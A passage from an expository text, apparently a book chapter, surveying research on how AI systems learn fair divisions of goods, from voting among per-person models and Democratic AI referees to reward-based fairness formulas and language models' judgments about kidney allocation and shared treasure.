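Freedman and colleagues present the study as a proof of concept and advise against using their scores in a real exchange. Their participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, and may not have known the outlook for someone with skin cancer in remission. A real exchange would need to involve patients, donors, doctors and hospital staff.

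### Letting models of people vote

A single set of scores merges everyone's views, so it hides who disagrees with whom. *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020) addresses differences between people's preferences, using survey data from the same research group at Duke University. Another approach is to train a separate model for each person and have the models vote on every case.

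Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019), in *WeBuildAI*, did this with 412 Food Rescue, a nonprofit in Pittsburgh. Shops and other donors call when they have food about to expire, dispatchers choose an organization to receive it, and volunteers drive it there. On a busy day, one dispatcher handled more than 100 donations. The dispatchers often chose whatever was convenient, and 20 percent of the organizations received 70 percent of the donations. Sending food to poorer neighbourhoods would be more equitable but could mean longer drives for volunteers.

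The researchers worked for a year with employees, volunteers, donors and people from the receiving organizations. Each participant compared 40 to 50 randomly generated pairs of organizations, which differed in features such as travel time, local poverty and the time since their last donation. The researchers left out addresses and types of organization because participants might have used them to guess the clients' race, sex or age. They used each person's answers to estimate a weight for every feature, then scored each organization by the weighted sum of its features. This model resembles the Bradley-Terry model but assumes a slightly different pattern of random variation in people's answers. It predicted the answers better than the neural networks and decision trees the researchers also tried, probably because a few dozen comparisons per person are too few for a more flexible model to do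 better.

Participants could also write their own rules by assigning points to each feature. Lee and colleagues tested the learned models and the handwritten rules on 50 new comparisons from each person. Among the 14 people with complete results, the learned models matched an average of 83 percent of answers and the handwritten rules 78 percent. Results varied widely between people. For one volunteer, the learned model matched 56 percent of her answers, barely better than guessing, while her own rule matched 80 percent.

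Fifteen people chose between a model learned from their choices and a rule they had written themselves. Ten picked the learned model and five picked their own rule. One man from a food pantry picked his rule even though it matched 76 percent of his answers and the learned model matched 90 percent. He trusted the rule because he had thought it through, and he did not trust his answers to the comparisons. Another participant had sometimes favoured large organizations and sometimes small ones, but when she wrote her rule, she decided that size should not matter. For people like these, a model that copies their choices more accurately can represent their beliefs less well.

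Once each person has a model, the system can hold a vote on every donation. Each model ranks all the organizations that could receive the food, and the system combines the rankings with the Borda rule. If there are m options, the first gets m − 1 points, the second m − 2, and so on down to 0. Suppose three models rank pantry A first, B second and C third, while two rank B first, C second and A third:

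| Pantry | Points from three models | Points from two models | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| B | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| C | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Pantry B wins, although most models rank A first, because no model ranks B last. This is an attractive compromise if the two models that oppose A represent people with a serious objection. But the result also depends on C, which has no chance of winning. If C closes for the day, A beats B by 3 points to 2. Lee and colleagues chose the Borda rule because it is fairly simple and holds up well when the rankings contain errors, as a model's predictions always do.

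The participants also decided how many votes each group should have. All but one thought the groups should have different amounts of influence. On average, they gave 46 percent of the votes to the nonprofit's staff, 24 percent to the receiving organizations, 19 percent to volunteers and 11 percent to donors. Only three employees took part, so each had about 15 votes out of 100. Voting among models does not settle who should have a model. The people who eat the food had none, and staff of the receiving organizations spoke for them, partly because these clients usually did not know how the food reached them.

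The system shows a dispatcher the 12 highest-ranked organizations, with an explanation of how each group's models ranked them, and the dispatcher makes the final choice. In a test on past donations, the algorithm distributed food more equitably than the human dispatchers had, and no less efficiently. A system trained on the dispatchers' decisions would probably have learned to favour the convenient organizations, so it matters whose choices a designer copies and whether those people made them under time pressure.

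Voting also cannot add options that nobody offered. *What if I Don't Like any of the Choices?* makes this kind of objection, using school assignment algorithms as its example. It argues that collecting individual preferences can hold back progress toward social and distributive justice, and that people need more expressive ways to take part. In the storeroom, models of the workers could vote on who climbs the shaky ladder, but not on replacing it unless someone had listed that option.

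### A common choice may not be a norm

Even a perfect prediction of what people choose may not reveal their norms. Malle, Rosen and colleagues (2020), in *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots*, count an instruction as a norm only if enough people both follow it and demand that others do. Queuing for coffee passes this test, but adding milk doesn't, because people don't demand that others add it. Most people might give a heavy box to the younger of two workers without thinking it wrong for the workers to take turns. A robot that copied them would treat their habit as a rule, even though they don't demand it of others.

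Norms also depend on the setting. Malle and colleagues showed 80 people pictures of places such as a library, a beach and a restaurant, and asked what people are supposed to do or not allowed to do there. The researchers then listed the ten most common prescriptions for each of eight settings. Of these 80, 70 appeared for only one setting. These norms mostly concern everyday conduct rather than division, but they are a reason to doubt that choices from an online game will carry over to a warehouse or a hospital.

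Malle and colleagues think that learning by observation alone is misleading and that writing out every norm in advance may be too cumbersome. They propose asking community members for an initial set of norms, then having the system suggest actions in particular situations. People give feedback on the suggestions, first on a screen and later in virtual reality, before a physical robot acts on them. For the storeroom robot, this would mean asking workers which divisions they would object to, as well as which one they would choose.

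### What a Turing test can measure

In 1950, Alan Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a test of whether a judge could tell a machine from a person in conversation. For division, the equivalent test is whether a model's decisions look like a person's. Victor and colleagues used it to assess whether their model followed social norms, and found that people saw its decisions as both similar to human ones and morally acceptable. The second finding does not follow from the first, since selfishness, carelessness or prejudice can make a decision look human.

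Freedman and colleagues note that people often show biases, such as racial and gender discrimination, that they themselves reject and would want a machine to avoid. Suppose that when a man and a woman have equal claims, people give the man the larger reward 60 percent of the time. A model that copies people perfectly will do the same. Because it has learned the bias, a judge who compares its decisions with people's will find no difference, however many she sees, and will pass the model.

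The judge could notice the bias if she compared the model with an even-handed allocator instead, but only if she saw enough decisions. Suppose she sees a single decision without knowing which of the two made it. If she guesses "biased" whenever the man gets more, she will be right 55 percent of the time. If she sees 100 decisions from the same source and guesses "biased" when the man gets more in at least 55 of them, she will be right about 84 percent of the time. The model's divisions may therefore be unacceptable as a whole even when each one looks acceptable.

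A good allocator can also fail the test. People change their answers to hard questions, so always treating identical cases alike might reveal that an allocator is a robot. Its designer could help it pass by adding random variation, but this would make it less fair to workers who expect equal treatment in equal cases.

The number of judges also matters. If 10 out of 20 judges correctly identify the machine, the result matches the rate expected from guessing, but it is also compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 27 to 73 percent. It therefore cannot establish that people and the model are indistinguishable.

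To measure acceptability, a researcher could ask people how appropriate a decision is, without asking who made it. The judges would rate decisions by the model, by people and by a simple rule such as maximin, without knowing which was which. They would see some decisions one at a time and others as a series, with the recipients' age and sex listed, so that they could notice any pattern. If they rated the simple rule as highly as the model, the storeroom's owner could use the rule and tell the workers exactly how the robot decides.

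## Can an agent be trained to find a division that people prefer?

An agent that imitates people learns from divisions they have already made and treats the amount to divide as fixed. But in a storeroom, that amount may depend on how the robot divides it. If the robot splits every bonus equally, workers may put in less effort, and if it pays the best worker too little, she may leave. Reinforcement learning suits this problem because an agent can learn from how people respond to the divisions it tries. Its designer still has to decide what to reward. *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent rewarded for winning people's votes. Other researchers have rewarded the total amount that people earn, or have written a fairness formula into the reward.

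### The investment game

Four people play the game for ten rounds. In each round, one player receives 10 coins and the other three each receive the same number, between 2 and 10. Each player puts some coins into a shared fund and keeps the rest. The fund grows by 60 percent, and a referee divides it among the four. The more coins players have at the end, the more money they earn.

Koster and colleagues started with three simple rules for the referee. If eᵢ is the number of coins that player i receives, cᵢ is the number they contribute and C is the total contribution, the payout yᵢ is:

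- Equal shares: yᵢ = 1.6C/4
- Payment by contribution: yᵢ = 1.6cᵢ
- Payment by share of endowment: yᵢ = 1.6C × (cᵢ/eᵢ) / Σ(cⱼ/eⱼ)

The researchers call these rules strict egalitarian, libertarian and liberal egalitarian. The liberal egalitarian rule resembles Konow's accountability principle, because it holds players responsible for the share of their money they contribute but not for the amount they started with.

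Suppose the players receive 10, 2, 2 and 2 coins and contribute 5, 2, 2 and 2. The 11 coins in the fund grow to 17.6. The richer player has contributed half of their endowment and the others all of theirs, so the shares are 0.5, 1, 1 and 1, which add up to 3.5. Under payment by share of endowment, the richer player gets 17.6 × 0.5/3.5, or about 2.5 coins, and the others get about 5.0 each.

| Rule | Payout to the richer player | Payout to each poorer player | Richer player's coins after the round | Richer player's coins after contributing nothing |
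|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 4.4 | 4.4 | 9.4 | 12.4 |
| Payment by contribution | 8.0 | 3.2 | 13.0 | 10.0 |
| Payment by share of endowment | 2.5 | 5.0 | 7.5 | 10.0 |

Only payment by contribution makes it worthwhile for the richer player to contribute. Payment by share of endowment looks best for the poorer players, but if the richer player responds by contributing nothing, the poorer players' payouts fall from 5.0 to 3.2 coins, which is what they get under payment by contribution.

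In an experiment with 756 people, players' behavior was largely consistent with these figures. The richer player's contributions fell over the ten rounds under equal shares and rose under payment by contribution. Under payment by share of endowment, the poorer players quickly learned to contribute more, but the richer player's contributions stayed flat.

### Training a referee on simulated players

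A learning agent needs far more games than people could play with it, so Koster and colleagues built simulated players. They trained a neural network on records of more than 4,000 people playing earlier versions of the game. The network predicted how many coins a person would contribute in the next round, based on everyone's endowments, contributions and payouts so far. Four copies of it could then play a whole game.

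The simulated players also needed a way to vote. Pilot tests had shown that the best predictor of a person's vote was their payout relative to their endowment. If R is a player's total payout over the game divided by their endowment per round, the simulated player votes for rule A over rule B with probability

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−1.4(R_A − R_B)))

A player who receives 2 coins per round and would get 2 more coins in total under A therefore votes for A 80 percent of the time. The player who receives 10 coins per round would need 10 more in total to be equally likely to vote for A. An agent trained to win these votes has a strong incentive to favour the poorer players, because their votes take fewer extra coins to win and they outnumber the richer player.

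The agent was another neural network. In each round it received the four endowments and contributions, and produced four percentages for dividing the fund. It had no memory of earlier rounds, which made its rule easier to describe. The researchers had it compete against payment by share of endowment, the rule that had won a tournament among simulated players. After each batch of simulated games, they adjusted the network to win more votes, repeating this 10,000 times.

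Finally, they tested the learned rule on new people. Each group of four played ten rounds under the learned rule and ten under a rival, in random order, and then voted for the rule they wanted to play under again for money. The chance of playing under a rule again equalled its share of the four votes, so nobody could gain by voting against their real preference.

### Votes for the learned rule

The learned rule won more votes overall than each of its rivals. The preprint, *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), also gives the votes for each set of endowments:

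| Rival rule | Votes for the learned rule, all endowments | Endowments of 10, 2, 2, 2 | Endowments of 10, 10, 10, 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 66.2% | 56.8% | 70.7% |
| Payment by contribution | 60.8% | 62.1% | 59.9% |
| Payment by share of endowment | 54.5% | 43.5% | 64.5% |
| Rule trained on rational players | 57.2% | 55.4% | 47.9% |

The learned rule did worst against payment by share of endowment when players were very unequal. Koster and colleagues combine the two most unequal conditions, in which the poorer players received 2 or 4 coins, and report that the learned rule won 47.4 percent of votes, which is not reliably different from half. In the 2-coin condition alone, it lost by 210 votes to 162. Players in the same group tend to vote alike, so this loss could be due to chance, but it gives no reason to prefer the learned rule in that condition.

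A second agent, trained on rational players instead of simulated people, shows why the human data mattered. These players were programs that adjusted their contributions to maximize their own earnings. When endowments were unequal, the agent paid almost everything to the three poorer players. In games with real people, the richer player soon stopped contributing, and the whole group earned less than under the rule learned from human data. When everyone had 10 coins, the two rules were about equally popular.

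Players also preferred the learned rule to human referees. The researchers recruited 61 former players as referees, trained them for up to an hour and paid them 2 pounds for every vote they won. Players did not know which referee was human, and 62.4 percent chose the learned rule (63.3 percent in the preprint). The human referees gave too little to poorer players who contributed most of what they had. But they had practised on only a few games, so the result does not show that an experienced referee would lose.

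These votes reflect players' own interests as well as their views of fairness. In a questionnaire after the vote, players said which referee was fairer, which was better for everyone and which was better for them personally. All three answers predicted their votes, but the answer about personal benefit was by far the best predictor. A storeroom robot trained this way would learn which divisions workers would vote for as recipients, and those may differ from the divisions they would choose for two strangers.

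### What the agent learned, and whom a majority can ignore

The learned rule mostly pays people according to the share of their endowment they contribute, but it returns almost nothing to anyone who contributes less than about half. It therefore supports players who start with little and penalizes those who let others pay. Koster and colleagues point out that it does not match any single philosophy of justice.

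An agent that maximizes votes could learn to favour a majority at the expense of everyone else. The researchers acknowledge this risk but argue that it is less serious in their game because the disadvantaged players are in the majority, as they usually are in real income distributions. For other uses, they suggest changing the training goal to protect minorities, much as laws do. They also present the method as a way to develop policies, with people then deciding whether to adopt them.

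The reply depends on who is in the majority. When the endowments are 10, 2, 2 and 2 coins and everyone contributes everything, the fund grows to 25.6 coins. The three poorer players could take all of it and get 8.5 each, but they would get only 3.2 each once the richer player stopped contributing. The richer player has some protection because they can withhold money that the others need.

Suppose that three players receive 10 coins each and a fourth receives 2. If everyone contributes everything, payment by contribution gives the richer players 16 coins each and the poorer one 3.2. A rule that gave the poorer player nothing would pay the others 17.1 each. If the poorer player then stopped contributing, the others would still get 16 each. The majority therefore risks nothing by excluding this player, and an agent trained only to win votes could learn to do it. None of the elections included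 such a group. A part-time storeroom worker whose absence would hardly affect the others' bonuses would be in the same position, and a guaranteed minimum payment would protect that worker better than a vote.

### Training without a rival, and workers who game the training

Democratic AI needs a rival rule to train against, and the choice of rival can influence what the agent learns. *HCMD-zero* (2022) removes the need to choose one. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. People first played the investment game twice under a random rule and voted for the game they preferred. Because random variation made the two games differ, the votes contained some information about what people liked. The researchers trained simulated players on these records, used them to train a better rule, tested two copies of that rule on new people and repeated the process.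 After about seven cycles, the resulting rule was more popular than strong rules that people had designed.

Repeating the process also addresses a problem with simulated players, which imitate people who played under earlier rules. People may behave differently under a new rule, so a designer needs data from games under that rule to make the simulated players accurate, but needs accurate simulated players to find a good rule.

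Fresh data do not help if people behave strategically. Tacchetti and colleagues warn that participants who know their behaviour will train the agent may try to influence the result. For example, a worker could put in less effort whenever her bonus was below a certain amount, so that the robot learned to pay her more than necessary.

### A shared resource that can run out

In the investment game, every round starts with the same number of coins. Fisheries and forests work differently, because what people take now affects what is left later. Koster, Pîslar and colleagues studied this problem in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (2025), using a pool that starts at its maximum of 200 units. In each round, an agent gives units from the pool to four players. The players keep some and return the rest, and the returned units grow by 40 percent.

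If each player gets 50 units and returns five-sevenths of them, the pool refills exactly, because 5/7 × 1.4 = 1. Each player keeps about 14 units per round. If one player keeps all 50, the pool falls from 200 to 150. An agent that always gives equal shares will still give that player a quarter of the pool in the next round, so everyone has a reason to return less. An agent that divides the pool in proportion to what each player last returned will give that player nothing, and the player, with nothing to return, can never rejoin the game.

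Both problems occurred with real people. Only 5 percent of games lasted all 40 rounds under equal shares, compared with 60 percent under proportional shares, but none of the games under proportional shares that lasted all 40 rounds still had all four players taking part.

The researchers trained an agent on simulated players to maximize the total that all players kept, a goal that didn't include votes or equality. With new human players, the agent produced a total about 150 percent higher than proportional shares did. It also reduced inequality, with a Gini coefficient of just over 0.2, compared with just under 0.4 for proportional shares. The coefficient is 0 when everyone has the same amount and approaches 1 when one person has everything. The agent shared units roughly equally when the pool was full and favoured people who returned more when the pool was low. When players returned nothing,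 it typically excluded them for one to five rounds and then made them a generous offer. Equality raised the total in this game because players with nothing could not help refill the pool.

The researchers then wrote a simple rule that worked in a similar way. It gives player i

w × R/4 + (1 − w) × R × cᵢ/Σcⱼ

where R is the number of units in the pool, cᵢ is what the player last returned and w = (R/200)²² is the weight on equal shares. This weight is 100 percent when the pool is full, 32 percent at 190 units, 10 percent at 180 and only 0.2 percent at 150. At 150 units, a player who returned nothing gets less than a tenth of a unit, too little to return anything. Once the others have rebuilt the pool to 190, that player gets about 15 units and can take part again.

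In a second experiment, the simple rule produced about as large a total as the trained agent and distributed it more equally. The researchers later trained a new agent on more data, and it achieved a higher total than the simple rule but still distributed it less equally. In both experiments, people preferred the simple rule and considered it fairer and easier to understand. The comparison was uneven because the instructions explained how the simple rule worked but said only that the trained agent aimed to make everyone as much money as possible. People may therefore have preferred the simple rule as much because it was explained as because of how it divided the money. A storeroom's owner could still copy the approach by training an agent in simulation, finding out what makes it successful and giving the robot a rule that the workers can check.

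All the players in this study lived in Britain or the United States, and the agent could limit how much each of them received, which is hard to do in an open fishery. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (Oin, Zou and Wang, 2026) examined networks in which players belong to several overlapping pools. Equal shares reduced cooperation to almost nothing, while proportional shares kept it at about 50 percent with a Gini coefficient of about 0.65. A trained agent raised cooperation to nearly 100 percent and lowered the Gini coefficient to about 0.3. However, the players were simple programs that changed strategy according to their payoffs, so the results apply to people only if people would respond in the same way.

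### Writing fairness into the reward

A designer can also skip the votes and reward an agent directly for fair results. In an early example, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, trained groups of five agents whose rewards followed Fehr and Schmidt's inequity-aversion formula. The formula compares payoffs at a single moment, but agents in a video game receive rewards at different times. The researchers therefore gave each agent a running total that fades:

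new total = (fraction kept) × (old total) + latest reward

If each agent's running total keeps 90 percent of its value at each step, and one agent eats an apple a step after another did, the gap between their totals is 0.1 apples. Without the running totals, the agents would be penalized for a gap of a whole apple even if they took turns perfectly.

In one of the two games, apples grew only if some agents left the orchard to clean the water supply. Ordinary agents failed to cooperate, but agents that disliked being ahead did much better. They lost reward as soon as they ate apples while others cleaned, so they did not have to learn that dirty water now meant a lack of apples later. In the other game, apples grew back only if agents left enough unpicked. A dislike of being behind helped more here, even when only one of the five agents had it, because that agent fined those who took too much.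 The same dislike did not improve cooperation in the cleaning game.

The strongest results came with a weight of 5 on being behind and 0.05 on being ahead. Both weights are far from the averages that Nunnari and Pozzi found for people, so the formula was a training aid here, not a realistic model of human feelings. It would also be a strange goal for a robot that works with people, because the robot would give up some of its own reward to make a worker who was ahead of it lose only slightly more than the robot did.

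More recent methods usually reward the whole group's result with a welfare function, a formula that turns everyone's benefits into a single score. *Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists maximin, Nash welfare and the generalized Gini function as possible goals. The generalized Gini function sorts people from worst-off to best-off and gives the most weight to the worst-off. For two workers, it is

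G = w × (smaller benefit) + (1 − w) × (larger benefit)

where w is between 0.5 and 1. Applied to the storeroom plans B (6, 9), C (5, 13) and D (4, 16), it selects D if w is below 0.75, C if w is between 0.75 and 0.8, and B if w is higher. *FairDICE* (2025), which balances several goals instead of several people, uses another adjustable formula that moves from the greatest total through Nash welfare to maximin. Either formula lets a designer choose how much output to give up. Moving from D to C costs 2 units of total benefit, and moving on to B costs another 3.

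*A General Incentives-Based Framework for Fairness in Multi-agent Resource Allocation* (2025) distinguishes welfare functions from methods that measure inequality separately and combine it with the total. A separate penalty for inequality can lead an agent to choose a plan that is worse for everyone. If the storeroom robot maximizes the total minus twice the gap between the workers, plan A (5, 5) scores 10 and plan B scores 9, so the robot chooses A even though both workers would be better off under B. An agent that maximizes the generalized Gini function always avoids this mistake, because the function's value rises whenever both workers gain.

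Even a reasonable formula can lead to a policy that people would reject. Tacchetti and colleagues describe the AI Economist, an agent that set taxes in a simulated economy and shared the revenue equally. Its reward was productivity multiplied by a measure of equality. The agent learned to take more than half of each extra unit of income at every income level, and up to 80 percent from people with lower incomes. Few voters would probably support these taxes, but the agent's reward did not depend on people's opinions of them.

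The designer also has to decide when to measure fairness. Suppose each day the robot can give one worker 10 units and the other nothing, or give both 4. If its reward each day depends on the smaller amount, it will give both 4, and each will have 8 after two days. If its reward depends on the smaller two-day total, it will give 10 to a different worker each day, and each will end up with 10. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that an agent generally cannot break a goal based on totals into separate rewards for each step, which makes the agent harder to train.

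The same paper argues that an agent should maximize the welfare of expected returns, the average amount each recipient would get over many repetitions. The paper applies this to competing goals, but applying it to people would mean judging fairness *ex ante*. The robot would then rate a single coin toss for all 20 units as highly as having the workers take turns. To prevent this, the designer would have to base the robot's reward on what each worker actually receives over the two days.

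## Do language models divide things as people do?

Training an agent on people's choices or votes takes thousands of human decisions. The storeroom's owner could avoid collecting these by describing the workers and items to an existing language model and asking it for a fair division. Researchers have compared models' answers with people's in several settings. The answers mostly agree on easy cases and differ most where people disagree with one another.

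### Composing a division or picking one

Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, gave four models ten problems that the economists Dorothea Herreiner and Clemens Puppe had earlier put to people. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and each answered every problem 100 times. All four date from 2024, and newer models have since replaced them. In most of the problems, the model was a third party and had to propose the fairest division of a few items. One problem also included 5 units of money, each worth 1 to everyone:

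| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to person 1 | 45 | 30 | 25 |
| Value to person 2 | 35 | 40 | 25 |
| Value to person 3 | 50 | 5 | 45 |

If person 1 gets item 1, person 2 item 2 and person 3 item 3, their benefits are 45, 40 and 45. Giving the money to person 2 brings everyone to 45. In the questionnaire, 55 percent of people proposed this division. GPT-4o proposed it 8 percent of the time and Gemini 2 percent, and the other two models never did. Person 3 would still envy person 1, because item 1 is worth 50 to person 3. Giving the money to person 3 instead removes the envy but leaves benefits of 45, 40 and 50. 13 percent of people proposed that, and Gemini was the only model that did.

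Most of the models did not use money to compensate the person with the less valuable items. When everyone valued the items identically, all except GPT-4o split the money evenly. Suppose two workers both value a radio at $6 and a lamp at $4, and have $4 to share. If one gets the radio and the other gets the lamp, an even split of the money leaves them with totals of $8 and $6. Giving $1 to the worker with the radio and $3 to the other leaves both with $7.

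The results changed when the models chose from a list of four or five divisions instead of composing their own. In one problem without money, a third of people had proposed the perfectly equal division. GPT-4o proposed it once in 100 attempts and the other models never did, but GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked it more than 80 percent of the time when it was on the list. Llama and Gemini almost never picked equal divisions from a list, and Gemini most often picked the division with the greatest total.

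The models' explanations suggest that composing was harder partly because they typically handed out items one at a time to whoever valued them highly, which rarely ends in equality. They also made mistakes when comparing numbers. Newer models are much better at mathematics and could probably find the 45–45–45 division easily, but they would not necessarily prefer it.

It is also unclear how closely a model should match these human answers. In nine of the ten problems, the most equal division was not Pareto optimal, so people who chose it passed up a division that would have made someone better off and nobody worse off. The hotel managers in Gates and colleagues' experiment, who picked from ready-made options, almost never followed equality, so people's answers may also depend on whether they compose a division or pick one.

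### When "fair" means the greatest total

Ten problems are too few to establish a general tendency. In *Fairness Perceptions of Large Language Models*, Cookson, Ebadian and Shah (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to divide items fairly in thousands of randomly generated problems, typically with five people and 15 items. They measured how close each division came to the greatest possible total value and to EF1 (envy-free up to one good). The EF1 score is the largest fraction α for which each person values their own bundle at least α times as much as anyone else's bundle with one item removed. They did not compare the models' divisions with people's.

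On average, the models reached 92 to 94 percent of the greatest total but had EF1 scores of only 17 to 36 percent. A conventional program that maximizes Nash welfare satisfied EF1 every time (a score of 100 percent) and still reached 86 percent of the greatest total.

Maximizing total value can conflict with avoiding envy. Suppose one worker values a radio, a lamp and a mug at 6, 3 and 2, and another values them at 7, 4 and 3. Giving everything to the second worker produces the highest total, 14, but leaves the first with nothing. If the first worker gets the radio and the second gets the rest, the total is 13 and neither envies the other. In the experiment, the models' EF1 scores fell as the gap between the workers' total valuations grew, while the total value of the models' divisions stayed high.

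These results do not prove that the models value the total more than fairness, because giving each item to whoever values it most is the easiest procedure and also maximizes the total. Cookson and colleagues also told the models to return only the division, so they could not work out a better procedure in writing. When the prompt listed everyone's values for an item on the same line, Claude and Gemini came closer to the greatest total, perhaps because it was easier to see who valued the item most.

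The wording of the goal made a larger difference. Cookson and colleagues defined EF1 in the prompt and asked for a division that satisfied it. Scores improved, but they still fell as the conflict between EF1 and a high total grew. They then posed the same task as a pure mathematics problem that did not mention fairness or dividing goods. GPT-4o's and Gemini's scores held steady, but Claude still favoured the total. The researchers concluded that the word "fairness" leads a model to mix the requested criterion with other ideas of what is fair. Whether a one-line description presented the items as heirlooms for siblings or machines for teams in a company made little difference.

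Telling a model to care about a criterion was less effective. When Hosseini and Khanna told their models that they cared about minimizing inequality, even GPT-4o produced the most equal division only about 17 percent of the time.

### Which facts count

Models may also weigh facts about recipients differently than people do. In *Language models assign responsibility based on actual rather than counterfactual contributions*, Xiang, Bigelow and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4 to give a bonus from 0 to 10 to each of two contestants who try to lift a box together. Each contestant has a strength, the most force they can produce, and an effort, the share of that strength they use. Force is strength times effort, and the pair succeeds if their combined force is at least the weight of the box.

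Suppose two contestants in a lifting task, Ana and Ben, have strengths of 4 and 10. If Ana uses 75 percent of her strength and Ben uses 30 percent, both produce a force of 3. The models gave such contestants similar bonuses, while people gave more to the one who tried harder. If both use half their strength, Ana produces a force of 2 and Ben 5. People gave equal bonuses in this case, but GPT-4o and GPT-4 gave more to the stronger contestant. Across 55 scenarios, people's bonuses correlated with effort at 0.97 for successful lifts and 0.98 for failed ones. The models' bonuses correlated most strongly with force, at 0.71 to 0.95.

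A storeroom robot that rewarded workers this way would pay Ben more for the boxes he moved with the better trolley. The prompt included exactly how hard each person worked, so the models did not have to work this out. They also did not have to divide a fixed sum, so the experiment can't show how much they would take from one worker to reward another.

The researchers suggest that internet text may emphasize results over effort, or that models are poor at considering what someone could have done. A follow-up, *Actual or counterfactual?* by Xiang, Bigelow and colleagues, tested ten models from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba on blame and credit instead of bonuses. Force again best explained the answers of most models. Larger models agreed more with people, mainly about who was to blame for a failed lift.

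*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared people's choices about which patient should receive a kidney with those of nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-R1 and three versions of Gemini. When two patients differed only in age or drinking, the models generally chose as most people did, favouring younger patients and lighter drinkers. Most people also favoured the patient with more dependants, but Claude 3.5 Haiku favoured the one with fewer. GPT-4o and two DeepSeek models agreed with people when dependants were the only difference, but not when age and drinking differed too.

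The models also combined facts more rigidly than people did. The researchers used the eight imaginary patients, differing in age, drinking and health, from Freedman and colleagues' survey. Every model agreed with people about the two highest-ranked patients and the two lowest. When ranking the other four, people tended to put age before drinking, while many models did the reverse. This difference is smaller than it sounds, because the survey's scores imply that only about 60 percent of people put age first.

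The DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, whatever the other facts. By the same scores, about two-thirds of people would choose a healthy 70-year-old over a 30-year-old who drank heavily and had cancer in remission. Under a fixed order of priorities, several disadvantages can never together outweigh an advantage that ranks higher.

### Judging one's own share

The models in these experiments divided things between others, but Han and colleagues put models in the position of a recipient. They gave the models the same questions about pirate treasure that 150 people had answered. Each model answered as 150 separate participants, each paired with one person and shown the same ten divisions in the same order.

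The models matched the paired person's answer 55 to 67 percent of the time. No model could have reached 100 percent, since people who saw the same question often disagreed. Better reasoning did not help. Phi-4, a fairly small model, scored highest, and DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, scored lowest. GPT-5.6-Terra, the newest model in the main comparison, scored 61 percent.

The models ranked the criteria in the same order as people, with envy-free divisions first, then proportional ones, then those that met only a weaker criterion. But most set a higher bar. The table shows how often people and five of the models judged a share to be fair, either by calling it acceptable or by declining to swap it:

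| | Saw only their own share | Saw everyone's shares | Asked if the share was acceptable | Offered a swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 80% | 86% | 73% | 31% |
| Phi-4 | 36% | 69% | 63% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-70B | 77% | 73% | 58% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 33% | 14% | 25% | 46% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34% | 19% | 28% | 26% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 33% | 19% | 30% | 26% |

The first two columns cover proportional divisions and two weaker kinds. People accepted most of these shares whether or not they could see what others had. GPT-5.6-Terra accepted a third of them, and fewer when it could see that someone else had a better share. The last two columns suggest that people distinguish between a share they would accept and one they would not trade, while GPT-5.6-Terra and Gemini 2.5 Pro treat the two almost alike.

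In one version, participants also knew how much the other pirates valued each share. When a swap was available that left both sides at least as well off, every model took one in more than 80 percent of cases, while people did so in fewer than half. Most models never made a swap that helped another pirate at their own expense, but a substantial fraction of people did, though some of them may have misread the numbers. The result doesn't show that a model wants treasure, because the prompt assigned it the role of a pirate with certain values and it consistently picked the option with the higher number.

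An agent with such a high standard of fairness could harm the person it represents. In the 6–5 split of the radio, lamp and mug, no division leaves both workers free of envy. An agent that insisted on an envy-free share for the worker offered the lamp and mug would still reject the offer. The worker might have accepted that share, worth 5, and could now end up with nothing.

The wording of the question also influenced which criterion a model used. Han and colleagues examined the written reasoning of three models, using another model to classify the main criterion in each answer. When the models saw only their own share, they mostly checked whether it was proportional. When they knew everyone's values and had to say whether the share was acceptable, they mostly checked for envy. When offered a swap, they usually considered only their own gain, unless the division was envy-free. A designer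 who asks an agent "Is this acceptable?" instead of "Would you trade?" may therefore unknowingly change the fairness criterion it uses.

### One answer where people give several

Even a model that always agreed with the majority would not represent the people who disagreed. In Dickerson and colleagues' first experiment, about 17 percent of people's answers were the less common choice for that pair of patients. The figure for the models ranged from 0.2 to 6 percent.

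The researchers defend comparing one model with a group of people, even though a single person also tends to repeat an answer. They argue that a hospital would consult the same model repeatedly, so its answers would replace those of many different people.

The models rarely expressed doubt, either. When they could toss a coin instead of choosing a patient, they almost never did, whereas McElfresh and colleagues' participants tossed it 30 percent of the time. Rewording the option as "I need more information" or "Both patients deserve the kidney" made little difference for most models.

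However, newer models do use chance when patients' habits may have contributed to their illness. Hosseini and colleagues tested 12 models on such cases in 19 configurations, with and without extended reasoning. Most chose at random in nearly every response. By contrast, 68 percent of people gave the kidney to the patient without the harmful habit. Models that reasoned before answering chose that patient only 9 percent of the time, and the others 25 percent.

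The models rated the patient about as responsible for the habit as people did, but they rated allocating the kidney on that basis as more unfair, at 5.6 on a seven-point scale compared with people's 3.9. The two patients were otherwise identical, so a model that disregarded the habit had no other basis for choosing. In the earlier study, the patients differed in several ways that models treated as relevant. Together, the results suggest that these models use a lottery when they treat the only difference as irrelevant, while people also toss a coin when relevant differences conflict.

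Some people would consider the newer models' policy fairer than the majority's. The models' policy doesn't suit a storeroom owner who wants a robot that follows the workers' norms, but it may be an advantage if she wants one that never penalizes workers for their habits.

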